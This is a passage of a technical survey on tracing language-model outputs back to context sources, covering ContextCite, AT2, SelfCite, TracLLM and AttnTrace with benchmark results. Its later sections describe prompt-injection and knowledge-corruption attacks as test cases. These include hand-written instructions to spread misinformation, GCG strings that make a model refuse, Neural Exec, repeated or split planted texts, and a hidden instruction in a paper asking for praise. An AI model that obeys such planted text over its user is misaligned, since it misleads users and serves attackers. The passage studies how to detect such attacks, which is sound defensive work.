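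ContextCite fits new weights to every response, while AT2 fits one set of coefficients per model and reuses it. To train the coefficients, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry ran 32 random ablations on each of 2,000 examples, then adjusted the coefficients until the sums of the scores correlated as closely as possible with the measured logits. This training takes 64,000 runs but happens only once per model. ContextCite, at 32 runs per response, reaches the same total after about 2,000 responses.

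From then on, scoring a response takes less than half as long as running the model once, measured with Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA. This holds even when AT2 has to recompute the attention weights because a fast implementation of attention doesn't store them.

On summaries and three question-answering datasets, AT2 did about as well as ContextCite did with many ablations. The same was true for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention again did poorly. Coefficients trained on a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task itself, and coefficients trained with single tokens as sources also worked when the sources were sentences. An operator could therefore train AT2 once for a model and use it for many kinds of documents.

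AT2 relies on attention weights, which do not capture how tokens in the context affect one another, so it can miss the effect of a combination of sources. The model also uses attention to form its whole distribution over the next token. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to text relevant to both, and a source that only made "dog" more likely may get credit for "cat". AT2 also requires access to the model's internals, while ContextCite requires only its probabilities.

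Cohen-Wang and colleagues also applied AT2 to models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The sources are then parts of the reasoning and of the context, if there is one. On DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, AT2 again performed about as well as ContextCite. In one example, the model answered that religious freedom for Egypt's Copts and other minorities is very important because it fosters "social harmony, economic diversity, and political stability". AT2 traced the answer to places in the reasoning where the same phrase occurs. This partly addresses the problem of the man born in 1990, because if the reasoning copied a fact from a document, a user can trace the answer to the reasoning and then the reasoning to the document.

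### A guarantee for leave-one-out

Neither AttriBoT nor AT2 comes with a proof that its errors are small. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved that, under one assumption, an algorithm can estimate the leave-one-out effects of all n tokens in a context with a number of evaluations that does not depend on n. For an error proportional to ε, it needs

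O( √(log(1/ε)) / ε )

evaluations and succeeds with a probability of 99%. Halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles the work, but doubling the length of the context adds no evaluations. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor.

The algorithm gives each token i a variable wᵢ that can vary continuously from 0, which leaves the token in place, to 1, which removes it from the model's attention. The log-probability of the response is then a smooth function of these variables, and one can expand it as a Taylor series around the full context. The algorithm computes the first-order terms exactly. These describe how the log-probability changes when one variable changes slightly. It estimates the higher-order terms, which describe curvature and interactions between tokens, by changing all the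 variables together in random directions. Where these estimates look least reliable, it removes the token and measures the effect directly.

The assumption, called stability, is that for every B > 0 the terms of order r satisfy

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ

where ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ is the combined size of all terms of that order, and α(B) does not grow with the length of the context. The higher-order terms must therefore shrink very quickly, however many tokens could interact.

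The evidence that real language models behave this way is thin so far. Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B twelve short passages, one of which mentioned a coating that turns blue when heated, and asked what color the coating turns. They measured the effect of that passage directly and applied the algorithm to the other eleven. The estimated size of the terms fell over the first four orders, which is consistent with stability but cannot establish it for all orders or for longer contexts. Liaw and colleagues call the experiments "extremely minimal" and note that removing the twelve passages one by one might have been faster. Each evaluation also takes more computation than an ordinary run of the model because it includes derivatives. The guarantee concerns leave-one-out effects, so even a perfect estimate would give each of two copies of the same fact a score of about zero.

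## Using the scores to check statements, improve answers and find planted text

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried three uses for ContextCite's scores. Each begins by keeping the k sources with the highest scores. In the first, the model judges its own answer from those sources. In the second, it answers the question again from them. In the third, a person looks through them for text planted by an attacker.

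### Checking an answer against its top sources

If the sources that led a model to make a statement don't support it, the statement may well be wrong. To test this idea, Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, with a word or short phrase where possible. They then took these steps for each answer:

1. Run ContextCite with 256 ablations and keep the k highest-scoring sentences.
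2. Have the model merge the question and its answer into one statement, such as "The capital of France is Paris."
3. Show the model only the kept sources and ask whether one can conclude that the statement is true.
4. Use the probability of the reply "yes" as a verification score.

On HotpotQA, where each context consists of several short documents, the model received the full text of every document that contained a top-k sentence, so with k = 1 it received one document.

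The ContextCite paper measures success by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher verification score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect scoring gives 1. When the model scored its answers using the full context, the AUC was only about 0.6 on HotpotQA and a little below 0.7 on Natural Questions. Using only the top sources raised it by up to 5.0 points on HotpotQA and 4.8 on Natural Questions. At an AUC of 0.65, the model still ranks the wrong answer above the right one in 35 of 100 such pairs, so a low score is only weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

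The experiment compared the top sources with the full context, but not with other ways of shortening the context. One that needs less compute, such as keeping the sentences most similar to the answer, might have helped as much. The method could also reject true statements that the model knew from training, because the top k sources may then be arbitrary sentences. The instructions partly guarded against this by telling the model to say when the context did not contain the answer.

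### Answering again from less context

The same selection can produce a new answer. The model answers from the full context, ContextCite finds the k most influential sources, and the model answers again with only those. Cohen-Wang and colleagues graded the answers by F1, which for short answers usually measures how many words they share with the reference answer. The table gives the change in points relative to using the full context, for both checking and answering:

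| k | HotpotQA, checking (AUC) | HotpotQA, answering (F1) | Natural Questions, checking (AUC) | Natural Questions, answering (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5.0 | −1.3 | – | – |
| 2 | +3.3 | +2.7 | – | – |
| 4 | +1.4 | +3.1 | +2.5 | −0.4 |
| 8 | +1.5 | +1.3 | +4.8 | +0.6 |
| 16 | +1.2 | 0.0 | +3.3 | +1.2 |
| 32 | – | – | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| 64 | – | – | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| 128 | – | – | −0.4 | −0.1 |

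Keeping too few sources removes facts that the answer needs, while keeping too many barely changes the context. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one document, which explains why keeping only one made the answers worse. Using one document was still the best setting for checking answers, perhaps because one influential document that doesn't support an answer is enough to cast doubt on it.

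The gains in F1 are small. If pruning changed whether the answer was right on a tenth of the 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about one point. The gain of 1.3 on Natural Questions could then be chance, while the gain of 3.1 on HotpotQA is less likely to be. Both gains required 256 extra runs of the model per question.

Pruning can correct a wrong answer even though it keeps the sources that led to it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can fail. It may rely on the wrong sources, as when it takes a figure from an article about GPT-4 to answer a question about GPT-4o. Pruning then keeps the misleading article. The model may also find the right sources but misread them because irrelevant text distracts it, and removing that text gives it a better chance. Pruning should help only with distraction, so the improvement suggests that distraction causes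 some of the errors.

AT2, which learns how much weight to give each attention head, greatly reduces the computation needed for pruning. On 4,000 HotpotQA examples, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that keeping the passages AT2 ranked highest improved F1 more than keeping those chosen by ContextCite with 32 ablations or by average attention. When they gave the model only the two passages that each question was written to require, it did substantially better than with the full context, which shows how much perfect selection could help.

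### Training a model to cite what it used

A reader who wants to check a statement personally needs a citation, and dozens of ablations are a slow way to produce one. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used ablations to train a model that writes its own citations. If a statement r cites the set of sentences E from the context C, its reward is

log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

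The reward is high if the statement is probable when the model is given only the cited sentences and improbable when it is given only the rest of the input. It is the sum of two quantities: how far the statement's log-probability falls when the cited sentences are removed, and how high it stays when only they are kept.

The SelfCite reward handles repeated facts better than leave-one-out, which gives the copies the same score as irrelevant sentences. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the log-probability falls by L if both are missing. The reward is then −L for citing an irrelevant sentence, 0 for citing one copy, and L for citing both.

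The simplest way to use the reward is to have the model write ten alternative citations for each statement and keep the best. To avoid doing this for every response, Chuang and colleagues also trained the model on 2,000 document-question pairs to prefer the best of the ten to its original citation. The best citations tended to be slightly longer, and at first the model simply learned to cite more. Its score on HotpotQA fell from 64.1 to 60.5. When they padded the original citations with random nearby sentences to equalize the lengths, the score rose to 71.5 instead.

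These scores are citation F1, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4o judges how fully the cited sentences support each statement and how many of the citations are relevant, and F1 combines the two. Chuang and colleagues started mainly from LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that another team had trained on citations produced with commercial models. Averaged over the five datasets of a benchmark called LongBench-Cite, the results were:

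| System | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| ContextCite, 32 ablations | 64.3 |
| ContextCite, 256 ablations | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained on ContextCite's citations | 65.7 |
| The same model after SelfCite training, best of ten | 71.5 |
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 |
| LongCite-8B after SelfCite training, best of ten | 79.1 |

The judge checks for support, so the metric is corroborative and puts ContextCite at a disadvantage. A reward based entirely on ablations still raised the score by 5.3 points, which suggests that, on these tasks, the sentences a statement depends on are largely the ones that support it. The F1 score doesn't measure whether the trained model's citations are faithful.

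The third and fourth rows show that ContextCite can supply the training data when no one has written any citations. Chuang and colleagues generated 11,000 examples this way. The training also lowered the model's score for correct answers from 71.7 to 64.6. They think this is probably because they did not mix in any general instruction data.

### Finding text that an attacker planted

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document so that a model reading it follows them instead of the user's instructions. The hidden instructions are often obvious once a person sees them, but few people read every article a chatbot retrieves. If the attack succeeds, the response depends on the planted text, so that text should have a high attribution score. A person could then look for it in only the few highest-scoring sources.

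Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this with three sets of successful attacks. They wrote the first set by hand, with goals such as spreading misinformation or switching the language of the response. For the second, an algorithm called GCG searched for a short string that would make the model refuse to summarize a Wikipedia article, and it succeeded in 22 of 1,000 attempts. The third used Neural Exec, an attack that wraps the planted instruction in text optimized to make a model obey it.

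| Model and attack | Cases | Planted text ranked first | Planted text in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, written by hand | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini, GCG | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B, Neural Exec | 91 | 99% | 100% |

The paper's main text reports that ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. This holds for the pooled cases (roughly 127 of 133), but more than two-thirds of those come from the Neural Exec set. The unweighted average of the three sets' rates is about 91%. The paper's table of these results appears to swap the citations for GCG and Neural Exec, so the labels here follow the paper's text.

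In one of the misses, the planted instruction told the model to mention a different variety of pool in an answer about a professional pool player. The model included the false detail, but most of the response still came from the genuine article, so the article's sentences scored higher than the planted one. Tracing only the false phrase might have worked better. In another miss, the model refused to summarize an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite's top source was a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model also refused without the planted string, so ContextCite was probably right, although the case counted as a failure.

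All of these contexts contained a successful attack. Some source ranks first even in a harmless context, so a high rank is not enough to show that someone planted text.

### Longer documents with several planted copies

A group at Pennsylvania State University has run harder tests and proposed two alternatives to ContextCite. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) planted the same instruction at five random places in documents of more than 10,000 words, which they split into 100-word passages. They also tested knowledge corruption, in which an attacker adds false documents to a collection so that a model retrieves and repeats them. In this test, the model received 50 retrieved texts, and the attacker had written five for each question. In both tests, the investigator already knows that an output is wrong, perhaps because a user has reported it, and wants to find the sources that caused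 it.

TracLLM narrows the search in stages. To find five sources among 112, for example, it would:

1. Split the context into eight groups of 14.
2. Score each group as a whole and keep the best five.
3. Split those into ten groups of seven, score them and again keep five.
4. Continue until each of the five groups holds a single source.

Wang and colleagues' search scores each group of sources by the probability of the output with that group alone, by leave-one-out, and by an estimate of the Shapley value, then takes the highest of the three. The Shapley estimate measures how the output's probability changes as groups are added in different orders. It uses only the largest 20% of these changes, because a source that works only in combination with another has no effect in many of the orders. Wang and colleagues proved that with exact Shapley values the search finds the responsible sources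 in two idealized cases, when any one of them is enough to produce the output and when all of them are necessary. The proof requires the search to keep at least as many groups as there are responsible sources.

Two months later the group posted a faster method, *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026). It returns to attention weights but addresses two problems with averaging them. First, most tokens in a source carry little information about its influence, so AttnTrace averages only the five with the highest weights. Second, when several sources lead to the same output, the model's attention is divided among them, which makes each look less important. To reduce this effect, AttnTrace draws 30 random subsets, each with 40% of the sources, and averages the scores. If five copies of a text are planted, a subset contains two on average, so attention is divided among fewer copies.

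Every method had to name five sources, and precision is the share of those five that the attacker had planted. The table shows the results for prompt injection on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts, and for knowledge corruption on Natural Questions. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, and times are in seconds per response.

| Method | MuSiQue, precision | MuSiQue, time | Natural Questions, precision | Natural Questions, time |
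|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.24 | 32.5 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.83 | 179.5 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.87 | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 2.6 | 0.66 | 1.7 |
| Each source alone | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.89 | 144.2 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 21.7 | 0.96 | 8.5 |

ContextCite scores far above chance, which would give about 0.05 on MuSiQue and 0.1 on Natural Questions, but below both of the group's methods. Plain average attention also scores slightly higher than ContextCite and takes a fraction of the time. AT2 does well on MuSiQue but poorly on Natural Questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that divided attention affects AT2 too, and that the heads it learned to rely on may not suit every task.

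The group was testing its own methods. The five copies of the planted text also put methods that remove text at a disadvantage, which explains leave-one-out's poor results. Only about 16 of ContextCite's 500 ablations would have removed all five copies. An attacker could exploit this weakness by repeating the planted text. More ablations may not help, because TracLLM stayed ahead of ContextCite in a smaller test on ten documents even when both had more computing time.

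ContextCite's run times also depend on the number of ablations, which Wang and colleagues set to 500 so that it would take about as long as TracLLM. With 32 ablations, it would take about 26 seconds on MuSiQue, close to AttnTrace's time, though probably with lower precision.

In the table, scoring each source alone appears to work well for little compute, because any one copy of the instruction is enough to produce the output. It does much worse when planted texts work together. Wang and colleagues split an attack into two texts, one containing a false claim or phrase and the other an instruction to use it. Scoring each source alone then found only 14% of the planted texts for prompt injection and 36% for knowledge corruption, while TracLLM found 95% and 91%. In a similar test, AttnTrace found 98% and 99%. With a single planted text, TracLLM found 93% and 92%, against 84% and 78% for scoring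 each source alone. The single-text comparison left out ContextCite, so it doesn't show how much of ContextCite's deficit comes from the repeated copies.

AttnTrace needs a model's attention weights, which commercial services do not reveal, but it can use an open model's weights instead. Wang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to trace outputs that GPT-5 had written from MuSiQue documents containing three copies of planted text. Removing the five sources that AttnTrace ranked highest cut the attack's success rate from 60% to zero. They also asked GPT-4o-mini to review an 18,350-word research paper that contained a hidden instruction to praise it. AttnTrace traced the glowing review to the passage with the instruction in 36 seconds.

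Tracing can also help when nobody yet knows that an output is bad. DataSentinel, a prompt-injection detector that was not trained on long contexts, flagged every long document as malicious, including the harmless ones. When Wang and colleagues gave it only the three sources that AttnTrace ranked highest, its false alarm rate fell to 6%, but it missed up to 21% of successful attacks, depending on the type of attack.
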